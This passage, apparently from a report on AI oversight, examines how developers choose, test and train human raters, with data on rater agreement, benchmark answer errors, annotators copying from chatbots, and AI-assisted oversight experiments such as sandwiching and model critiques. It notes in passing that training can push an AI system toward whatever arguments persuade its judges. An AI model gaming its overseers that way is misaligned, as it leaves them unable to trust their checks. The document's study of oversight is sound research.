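| First nurse approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First nurse rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
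| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 doses. But both approve most doses, so they would often agree even if they never read them. If each approved 80 percent at random, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, for an agreement of 68 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two people have covered:

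κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The nurses' kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. There is no universal pass mark, but in a large test of psychiatric diagnoses, values from 0.60 to 0.79 counted as very good and values below 0.20 as unacceptable.

Disagreement limits how accurate people can be on average. Whenever the two nurses disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so 20 disagreements in 100 cases mean at least 10 errors each on average. Their average accuracy can't be higher than 90 percent.

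Agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, however. Suppose that 15 of the 70 doses that both nurses approved were for patients with failing kidneys, to whom the dosing formula didn't apply. Both nurses are then wrong on those 15 doses, and each is wrong on another 10 on average, so their average accuracy is 75 percent. The table and the kappa don't change. If the nurses settled every disagreement through discussion, kappa would rise to 1, but they would still be wrong about those 15 doses.

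A developer without any correct answers can still use agreement to estimate how much more data random error makes necessary. If two people have the same error rate e, err independently and agree on a share A of the items, the factor 1 / (1 − 2e)² for the extra data equals 1 / (2A − 1). For the nurses it is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 times the data that perfect overseers would need. The estimate is too low if the two people make the same mistakes.

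### How often experts agree

For HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians judged whether chatbots' answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of the cases. Because they approved about 77 percent of the time, pairs would agree on about 65 percent of cases by chance, so the actual agreement of about 78 percent corresponds to a kappa a little below 0.4. If every case has one correct verdict, the physicians' average accuracy was at most about 89 percent.

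Choosing different physicians would probably not have helped much. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by giving physicians more complete cases, although missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

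This level of agreement is not unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched 75 percent of the time, and 48 percent for one borderline category. Psychiatrists diagnosing major depression agreed with a kappa of 0.28.

Experts in other professions also disagree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, engineering and nursing. Professionals from each occupation compared unlabelled work by people and AI models, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. They agreed 71 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. Experts are therefore likely to agree less as models improve, even if the experts are as skilled as before.

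Narrower questions can produce almost perfect agreement. In *MKA* (2026), which also tests AI systems on professional tasks, three experts judged whether a piece of work met specific criteria about its facts, figures and structure. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time. The tasks differ from those in GDPval, but the form of the question probably explains much of the difference in agreement. Experts have to decide how much accuracy, style and formatting should count when they are asked which report is better, but not when they are asked whether a report gives the correct total. However, narrow criteria miss errors that nobody thought to list.

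How researchers combine the verdicts also matters. The two groups of professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked the systems almost identically, even though their scores for individual passages had a correlation of only about 0.5. Averaging over more than a thousand passages hides such differences, but a reward model learns from individual verdicts.

### Errors in expert-written answers

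Experts can also be wrong when they write the questions and answers themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, then examined the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers. The exam's organizers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18 percent. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers had not required a full check of the answers.

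*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam using outside specialists, AI models and a final round of expert decisions. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many of the revisions corrected ambiguous wording or notation, so these numbers don't mean most answers were wrong. But on the questions with a faulty statement or answer, the accuracy of eight AI models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the corrections. Clearer wording may explain some of the increase, and the reviewers had used AI models to find suspicious questions, which could favour answers that models tend to give. Even so, the models had probably given many correct answers that the exam marked wrong.

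The search for difficult questions may have made the problem worse. A question with a wrong official answer looks very hard, because any AI system that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Similarly, if a developer training a system sends experts only the items on which the system and an earlier label disagree, a large share of those items may be mislabeled.

The specialists who wrote and reviewed the exam had the right credentials, but a few minutes is not enough to verify a research-level answer. A hurried expert review may add confidence but little else. When Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers rate the most disputed stories again, one gave a different rating in about 20 percent of cases because of simple lapses.

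An expert's field may also be too narrow for the question, as a kidney specialist's is for a question about shingles. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, which they acknowledge made the test weak. GPQA suggests that the match between expert and question matters a lot, at least for questions that require advanced knowledge.

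### What a correct label costs

Price per correct label can be a misleading way to compare overseers. If 80 percent of the system's answers are right, someone who approves everything without reading it produces correct labels 80 percent of the time, very cheaply, but those labels contain no information about which answers are right.

How much more a specialist's label is worth than a crowd worker's depends on what the developer needs it for. Suppose crowd workers are right 70 percent of the time, specialists are right 95 percent of the time, and all their errors are random. For training data, the formula for random error makes one specialist's label worth about five crowd labels (0.9² / 0.4²). For a test set, where each verdict has to be reliable by itself, a majority vote needs 15 crowd workers to reach 95 percent, so the specialist is worth up to 15 times the crowd worker's price. If the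 crowd workers share a mistake, adding more of them may not correct it, and the specialist may be the better choice at any price.

Crowd ratings can also cost more than they seem to. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 (24 cents per rating) for three crowd ratings of each of 200 stories, and $187.50 (31 cents per rating) for the same number of ratings from teachers. But if the developer discards the 42 percent of crowd ratings from people who hardly read the stories, the remaining ones cost 41 cents each. Certified teachers from a freelance platform cost 44 cents per rating, so expertise cost little or nothing extra for this task.

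Expert labels are much more expensive when the work takes a long time to read. The full GDPval comparison used nine gradings for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each grading took an hour or more, so testing one model required about a year of full-time expert work. Training usually needs far more judgments than testing, so no developer could train a system on such work by having professionals read everything it produces.

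Developers have sometimes deliberately chosen more data over more checking. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who hoped that varied data from a crowd would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That was a reasonable choice for everyday conversations, where most errors were probably random or matters of opinion, but it would be a poor one for drug doses.

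Developers can also try to improve non-expert work with tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes collecting preference data for a reward model. Annotators without AI tools reached agreement rates of 81 and 76 percent on two groups of tasks. When people guided an AI model that could also draw on similar examples, the rates were 93 and 84 percent. These figures again measure agreement, not accuracy.

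### Taste and values

For some questions, expertise in the subject is the wrong qualification. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 judgments comparing literary excerpts by skilled human writers with excerpts by AI models. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly 8 to 1 on quality. The general readers preferred the AI writing, choosing it in 50 to 62 percent of cases depending on the model.

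Which group's judgment to use depends on the purpose. The public's choice is the correct answer for a publisher who wants to know what the public will enjoy, even if writing teachers disagree, but trained readers are the better guide when the aim is to help students write better. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also argues that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, and finds that lay readers mostly value accessible text and varied language.

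The trained readers had a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality, and the general readers had 0.08. For fiction, agreement this low may just mean that people like different things, though it would be alarming for drug doses. A developer who removed the dissenters to raise the kappa would delete the information the survey was meant to collect.

How much experts' judgments differed from lay readers' also depended on the AI system. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which experts preferred the human writing 82.7 percent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on the books of the author it was imitating, that share fell to about 38 percent, and the gap between experts and lay readers shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. This may be because fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had helped experts recognize the AI's work. Expert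 judges may therefore be worth paying for at one stage of training but not at the next.

Experts and the public sometimes agree. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that both therapists and general users rated AI answers above therapists' answers. This makes the extra cost of hiring therapists hard to justify if raters are judging whether an answer sounds clear and respectful. The ratings don't show that the answers would help a patient, which neither group could determine by reading them.

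In law, ordinary people's judgment can be the standard, as when a court asks how a reasonable person would have behaved. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on earlier research that asked laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions, and suggests that judges can use lay answers to check their assumptions about ordinary people. Lawyers would be the right overseers for an AI system that explains what a statute requires, but not for one that predicts how customers will understand a contract.

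The random sample of the public that Coyne describes is the right group to oversee questions of value, but many questions also involve facts. For example, the public can help decide whether a chatbot should discuss risky treatments, but physicians should judge how risky those treatments are. A developer can ask the two groups separately to avoid mistaking a popular answer about the risks for a correct one.

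### A choice for each type of task

The table gives a starting point for each type of task, which the developer should check with a test set. The row on computer code has the weakest support because it rests only on Wen and colleagues' experiment with student programmers.

| Type of task | Whom to start with | When to change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple labels for short, everyday texts | An AI model or several crowd workers | An expert check finds mistakes that most of them share | Snow and colleagues; *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* |
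| Quality of longer general texts | Trained annotators who compare texts side by side | They reward fluent text with poor content | Karpinska and colleagues |
| Facts that a reference work settles, such as a standard drug dose | Trained annotators with the reference and enough time | The rule might not apply to the case, which calls for an expert | The gabapentin example |
| Translation | Professional translators who mark each error | A crowd ranks systems as the professionals do, and a ranking is all the developer needs | Freitag and colleagues |
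| Advanced science and medicine | At least two experts in the exact field, with time to check sources | They still disagree, in which case the item is unfit for use as ground truth | GPQA; Zhai and colleagues |
| Long professional documents | Several experienced professionals, with narrow criteria where possible | The criteria miss errors that a full reading finds | Patwardhan and colleagues; *MKA* |
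| Computer code | Automatic tests, then experienced programmers | The system learns to pass the tests with faulty programs | Wen and colleagues |
| Taste | The intended audience | The aim is to teach or meet a professional standard, which calls for experts | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
| Values and public policy | A representative sample of the people affected | The answer depends on facts, which experts should supply first | Coyne |

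## Testing, selecting and training overseers

After choosing between crowd workers, trained annotators and domain experts, a developer still has to find individuals who can do the work. It usually starts with a qualification test and a trial task. During the real work, it adds hidden items with known answers, has annotators review each other, and promotes or removes people based on their results. These steps are good at catching careless people, but finding accurate ones is harder because it takes many items with known answers, and many tests have only a few.

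### Records on the platform

Developers can use crowd platforms' records as a first filter. On Mechanical Turk, a developer can admit only workers who have completed a certain number of tasks, or whose customers approved a certain share of their work. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested whether these records predict good work. More than 200 workers did each of two tasks. One was to mark every mention of two entities in a short document, and the other was to rate how positive or negative ten texts were.

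Workers with an approval rate below 99 percent did poorly on both tasks. The number of tasks a worker had previously completed was a less reliable guide. Among workers with the highest approval rates, those with more experience were better at marking mentions but not steadily better at rating texts. Each group had only about 15 workers. The groups that did best at marking mentions also had more people who looked at the task and declined it, so some of their advantage may come from knowing which jobs to avoid.

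Many customers require workers to have already completed 5,000 tasks, which takes about two months, mostly at very low pay. Kummerfeld recommends that developers start with a short task that has few or no entry requirements, then invite back the people who did well.

### The qualification test

Suppose a developer wants overseers who are at least 90 percent accurate and sets a test of 50 items with a pass mark of 45. An applicant who is right 80 percent of the time should fail, but has a 4.8 percent chance of passing by luck. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose which five items the applicant gets wrong, so the chance of exactly 45 correct answers is 2.1 million × 0.8⁴⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 3 percent. The chances of 46 to 50 correct answers make up the rest. On a test of 200 items with a pass mark of 180, the same applicant's chance of passing is about 1 in 10,000.

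| Applicant's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 50 items | Chance of passing with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 62% | 56% |
| 95% | 96% | 99.9% |

Even with a 4.8 percent chance of passing, many weak applicants can get through if enough of them apply. If 10 of 100 applicants are 95 percent accurate and the other 90 are 80 percent accurate, about ten strong and four weak applicants will pass the 50-item test. If the developer allows three attempts, each with new questions, about 12 weak applicants will pass and outnumber the strong ones. The longer test avoids this problem. To save money, the developer can give everyone 50 items and another 150 only to those who pass.

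The choice of items matters as much as their number. In a test for people who will check drug doses, about half the doses should be wrong, so that someone who approves everything can't get a good score. The test should also include the mistakes the developer most needs people to catch, such as omitting the factor for women or applying the formula to a patient whose kidneys have just failed.

Easy test questions mainly show whether applicants have read the instructions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) picked four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. In one, a speaker said that a $100 payment for getting vaccinated had come at a good time, and the correct label was "Support Incentives". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* would be a better model for a test of skill, because for each task it chose the ten texts on which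 AI models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. A developer who copies this has to establish the correct answers to the difficult texts first, which may require experts.

### The trial task

A trial task shows whether people can keep up the work for longer than a test lasts. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used a test and then a trial to recruit people to judge article summaries. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent.

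In the first step, the workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as correct grammar and faithfulness to the article. They then judged three summaries. The last one included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers. Despite their excellent records, 62 workers failed this check. Only 26 passed the whole test, which allowed one mistake. The test had at most 18 yes-or-no answers, so someone who was right 80 percent of the time would have had at least about a one in ten chance of passing.

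The second step was to rate 40 summaries, which took about an hour. Nineteen of the 26 started and 12 finished. The researchers accepted everyone who finished, so this step measured stamina and willingness more than accuracy. One of the 12 usually submitted ratings in less time than most people need to read the article. The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each person selected.

The selected workers agreed with each other far more than other workers did. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. On a new task, eight selected workers reached 0.53, while 276 workers who had not gone through the procedure reached 0.08. In the hour-long trial, the two workers who agreed most did so more closely than any pair among three researchers in the field.

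It's unclear whether the selected workers' ratings were correct, though. The researchers compared them with expert judgments on 50 questions and found a correlation of only 0.03. The uncertainty range was −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. The language model GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts, with a range of 0.41 to 0.96. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the trial.

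### Hidden items and removal

People who pass a test may stop trying once they have the job, so developers mix items with known answers into the real work without marking them. A developer might remove anyone who gets less than 70 percent of these hidden items right. But if it applies the rule after only ten hidden items, it will remove 12 percent of the people whose true accuracy is 80 percent and keep 38 percent of those whose true accuracy is 60 percent. After 50 hidden items, these figures fall to 3 and 10 percent. If one item in twenty is hidden, an annotator has to judge 1,000 items before the developer has 50 results. It is therefore better to talk to an annotator who scores low on the first few hidden items than to dismiss them.

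Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, used a 70 percent threshold with crowd workers who wrote and labelled sentences. They had already rejected 24 of 145 applicants after a writing test, and they removed only eight of the 99 who took part over five weeks. Because they treated the majority verdict as the correct answer, their rule could identify a careless worker but not a mistake that most workers shared.

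### Peer review and promotion

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding system. An AI model drafts a detailed description of a short video clip, an annotator writes a critique of its mistakes, and the model revises the description. Annotators need precise terms, for instance to distinguish a camera that moves forward from one that zooms in.

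More than 600 people applied, nearly all with experience in fields such as filmmaking or game design. They had to score at least 90 percent on several multiple-choice exams, and the project dropped anyone who failed any section three times. The paper gives different figures for the pass rate, from 3 percent to about one in six. Those who passed began by labelling single features of a video, such as the camera angle. After labelling more than 300 videos well, they could move up to writing critiques, and about 20 people did. They first practised on 100 descriptions that experts had already critiqued, comparing their own critiques with the experts'. About eight of them later became reviewers, who check and correct everyone else's work.

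Annotators and reviewers both earn more for accurate work. Annotators earn $30 for a set of ten videos, plus $5 if they get at least 90 percent of every task right, and lose up to $15 if their accuracy on any task is very low. Reviewers earn $15 a set when they find few mistakes and up to $35 when they find many. This could tempt reviewers to invent mistakes, but annotators can appeal, and managers check random samples. Reviewers are suspended if managers catch them in major errors three times.

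Peer review seems to have improved the data considerably. Cen and colleagues found that a model trained on the annotators' unreviewed critiques could identify the better of two descriptions 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a model trained on the reviewed critiques. The test material had gone through the same review, which may have favoured the second model.

The researchers also planted errors in good critiques to see which did the most harm. The model scored 47 percent when the critiques contained false corrections, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 57 percent when they left out a necessary correction, and 67 percent when they pointed out a mistake without saying how to fix it. On work of this kind, an annotator who "corrects" things that are right may do more damage than one who misses mistakes, so a developer should count the two kinds of error separately.

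### What training costs and what it can change

New annotators on the video project typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy. This training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason Cen and colleagues limited the first release to about 4,000 videos. They were short of trained annotators, even though each clip took only about 15 minutes to annotate.

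Their experience suggests that training can sometimes replace a professional background. A few people from outside the field, including some of the researchers, took more than three months to reach a professional level. But this group was small and unusually motivated, and the skill was narrow, with written rules for hundreds of visual features. It would take much longer to teach someone enough medicine to notice that a dosing formula doesn't apply.

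Experts can also teach annotators while they work by looking for mistakes that the whole group shares. Parrish and colleagues tried this with crowd workers who read a text and wrote three statements about it, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Workers tend to develop habits, such as putting "not" or "never" in the incorrect statement, and an AI model trained on their statements can then guess the label without reading the text. For two of the three groups of workers, linguists studied the statements each week, banned the words that gave the label away, and offered small bonuses for more varied writing. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

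The advice had a limited effect. The sentences contained fewer giveaways and made a harder test, on which models scored about 5 percentage points lower, but models trained on the sentences did no better on test sets from other sources. Including the linguists' time, the advice raised the cost of each sentence by 31 percent, or by 59 percent with the chatroom. Personal contact with experts through the chatroom had no measurable effect on the data beyond that of the weekly written instructions, although only about half of the workers in that group used the chatroom. The workers were writing examples, and people who grade answers might benefit more from discussing difficult cases.

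### Superforecasters and superjudges

High scorers on a test are partly lucky. If 1,000 people who are all 80 percent accurate take the 50-item test, about 48 will pass, but those 48 will average about 80 percent on a second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer looking for exceptional people should therefore retest the best scorers on new items before trusting the first result.

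Forecasting research suggests that some people have exceptional judgment. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, these "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years without regressing to the mean. Their success came from particular methods and ways of thinking, which improved with careful practice. They did better still in teams. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate, and the improvement remained one or two years later.

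In that essay, Irving and Askell propose a similar search for "superjudges", people who can reliably tell which side is right when AI systems argue. A developer might find such people, train them or combine them into teams. They suggest identifying good judges by comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of experts. For training, they list practice, peer review and argument mapping, in which people draw the structure of an argument. Teams could vote, discuss the question, or use a structured method such as Delphi, which forecasters already use.

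Superjudges could be harder to find than superforecasters. Forecasters get a score they can learn from, because events eventually show whether they were right. A judge gets no score when AI systems argue about a question that nobody can answer. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. Also, while nobody designs world events to fool forecasters, training can push an AI system towards whatever arguments persuade its judges, so a superjudge who did well against one system might do worse against the next.

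The proposal depends most on whether judging ability carries over between subjects. If it does, a developer can select judges on questions with known answers and use them on questions without known answers. Irving and Askell leave this open, but they point out that expert political forecasters may be worse than non-experts. A developer could test it by having the same people, trained in neither subject, judge arguments about drug doses and about contract law. Selection is worthwhile if the same people judge best in both subjects. If the two rankings have little in common, the developer needs a separate test for every subject and cannot select judges for questions that nobody can check.

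The evidence from people who judge AI output is indirect. Jones and colleagues found that participants who enjoyed effortful thought tended to be better at resisting persuasive chatbots, which suggests that a questionnaire could help select overseers. Participants also improved when they saw the correct answers. They could have become better judges, but they may simply have learned not to trust a chatbot that was always wrong.

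### Tests that reward agreement

Tests for overseers often measure how well their answers match someone else's, because agreement is easier to measure than accuracy. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, which made sense because the company wanted the contractors to apply its preferences. On factual questions, though, this kind of test also passes people who share the researchers' mistakes and may reject people who notice them.

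High agreement can be a sign of poor material. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, the workers who had no help from linguists agreed most about the labels, with an alpha of 0.71 compared with 0.66 and 0.64 in the other groups. Their sentences also had the most giveaways. A developer who chose the procedure with the highest agreement would have picked the one that produced the easiest sentences.

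When questions involve values, a test can also exclude most people who hold a particular point of view. Suppose that 30 percent of applicants are as careful and knowledgeable as the rest but disagree with the people who wrote the answer key about a quarter of the items. They match the key 10 percent of the time on those items and 90 percent of the time on the others. Everyone else matches it 90 percent of the time on all items. If the test has 40 items and a pass mark of 75 percent, nearly all the other applicants pass, but only 21 percent of this group do. Their share therefore falls from 30 percent of applicants to 8 percent of annotators.

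Kummerfeld warns that filtering can produce a biased sample, and suggests giving more weight to underrepresented people if the sample is large enough. That works only if enough people from those groups passed the test. A simpler precaution is to use only factual items in the test and check whether any group of applicants fails unusually often.

### Annotators who let a chatbot do the work

An annotator can pass every test and then use a chatbot to do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize texts, then looked for signs of AI in their keystrokes and wording. It estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. Language models summarize well, so the share could be lower for other tasks.

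People's own reports are similar. Xu, Zhang and Alvero surveyed around 800 users of Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a figure of 34 percent for open-ended questions on the same platform. The true share could be higher, since some people may not admit to it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Xu first heard about the problem from a colleague who had noticed that some answers were unusually long, contained few typos and were suspiciously nice.

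Contractors whom AI companies hire for their expertise also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI's models through other companies. All three said that the rules for reviewers forbid using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One described these dismissals as constant, but there are no figures on how common they are. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people avoid detection. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answers on purpose.

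These measurements mostly concern written answers. Someone who only clicks on the better of two answers saves less time by asking a chatbot, but also leaves no text for a reviewer to examine.

Crowd workers who secretly use language models don't always produce worse labels. On simple labelling tasks, models' labels match those of reference annotators more often than crowd workers' labels do, so a worker who copies from a model may appear unusually accurate. The developer then pays human rates for a model's answers and loses the independent check it hired people to provide.

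The loss is greatest when several people copy from the same model. Eleven independent annotators who are each 80 percent accurate reach a wrong majority on only 1.2 percent of items. If four of the eleven use the same chatbot, all four votes are wrong on any item the chatbot gets wrong. On those items, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the other seven annotators make a mistake, which happens 42 percent of the time.

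Ordinary hidden items won't reveal copying from a chatbot, because the chatbot will usually get them right. The developer should include some items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, and replace them as the chatbots improve. An annotator who does well on everything else but makes the chatbots' mistakes on these items is probably copying. Unusually fast work is another warning sign. Removing the temptation to copy also helps, as in the video project, where a model openly does most of the writing and people check it.

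## Giving less skilled overseers help from an AI

A developer can also give overseers an AI assistant that points out errors, looks up sources or suggests a verdict. If a layperson with an assistant could judge drug doses as well as a kidney specialist, the developer would no longer need the specialist. So far, such help has often made less skilled people nearly as accurate as the AI, but seldom more accurate. The AI can supply knowledge that people lack, but they still have to notice when the AI is wrong.

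### Sandwiching

To find out whether help can replace skill, researchers need people who lack the skill and some way to check their results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The model sits between two groups of people, because it is better at the task than the non-experts and worse than the experts. With drug doses, an experiment would go like this:

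1. The researchers choose a chatbot that knows more about doses than laypeople do, but makes mistakes that kidney specialists can recognize.
2. Laypeople try to get reliable recommendations out of the chatbot. They may question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not consult a specialist or anything a specialist has written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the recommendations are reliable.
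4. Specialists check the recommendations and compare them with what the chatbot produces under their own supervision.
5. If the laypeople failed, the researchers change the method and start again.

The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can later use it where no expert can check the result.

The design requires laypeople who know less than the chatbot and specialists who outperform it. If the laypeople already knew as much as the chatbot, their success would be little evidence that its help worked. Without the stronger specialists, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had misled the laypeople. Such specialists are getting harder to find, now that leading models answer more than 95 percent of some graduate-level science questions correctly.

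### Chatbots and critiques, 2022 to 2024

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with known answers in place of the experts. They hired ten people. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and the other five answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an unreliable chatbot and another 100 without it.

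| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 points or more above both the chatbot alone and people without it. But unlike real overseers, participants saw the correct answer after every question. The researchers also left out the best person on each task, who had scored 84 and 89 percent without help. This kept the chatbot's scores above the non-experts' scores but, as the researchers acknowledge, made it harder to see cases where help is useless.

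The participants may not have needed to judge the chatbot's answers at all. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who sent the chatbot more than one message about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot said. Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations, but a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy would have been enough. With four options per question, someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest scores 57 percent, as the unaided participants did. If the same person stops guessing and copies a chatbot that is right 57 percent of the time (its score with plain prompting), the result is

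0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is what people with the chatbot scored. The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will fade as models improve.

Other researchers had models write critiques, which list possible errors in an answer. Checking an alleged error should be easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and they found flaws that writers had deliberately hidden 50 percent more often. But the results suggested that models could sometimes recognize a bad summary without stating what was wrong with it, and an overseer can't check a flaw that no critique mentions.

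Critiques also contain false alarms. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in computer programs, then compared it with contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques listed more bugs, both real and imaginary.

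Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. That is useful because false corrections did more harm than missed errors in Cen and colleagues' video project. But all the contractors were programmers, and a beginner might not be able to tell a real bug from an imaginary one.

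### Two studies of confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues tested AI help on questions that participants would know little about. The questions, each with two possible answers, came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that it was right on three out of four.

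In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave a first guess, talked to the chatbot GPT-3.5, then gave a final answer. The instructions included tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after. Participants would have scored 75 percent if they had accepted the answer the chatbot gave when asked directly.

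Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. They scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But this group did clearly better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning strategies had no measurable effect.

The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Those with the list scored 73 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Among the first 67 participants, the list seemed to do harm, but this effect disappeared in a second wave with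 a $15 bonus per correct answer and looser rules about time. The list was part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40 percent of its suggestions would help a non-expert.

Ten more people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but its scores raise the possibility that seeing the answers helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones.

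These studies tested simple methods on questions with only two options, using models that are now old, so they don't show that every kind of help fails. They do show that a developer should compare any method with simply accepting the model's answers. Bowman and colleagues' participants did better than that baseline, but the participants in these studies did not.

### Why people side with the model

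In the second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that checks out makes the whole answer look more reliable.

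A layperson checking the recommendation of 800 mg of gabapentin a day for the 80-year-old woman might confirm that doctors estimate kidney function from age, weight and creatinine, that the arithmetic is right, and that 800 mg is within the range for a clearance of 33. The error is a factor omitted from the calculation, so checking the answer's claims doesn't reveal it, and the layperson ends up more confident than before. Someone who worked out the dose from the label before seeing the answer would have a better chance of noticing the omission.

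People also defer to the model without looking for support, which can be sensible. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time on their own will make fewer mistakes by copying a model that is right 75 percent of the time. But the developer already has the model's answers, so it learns nothing from an overseer who repeats them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

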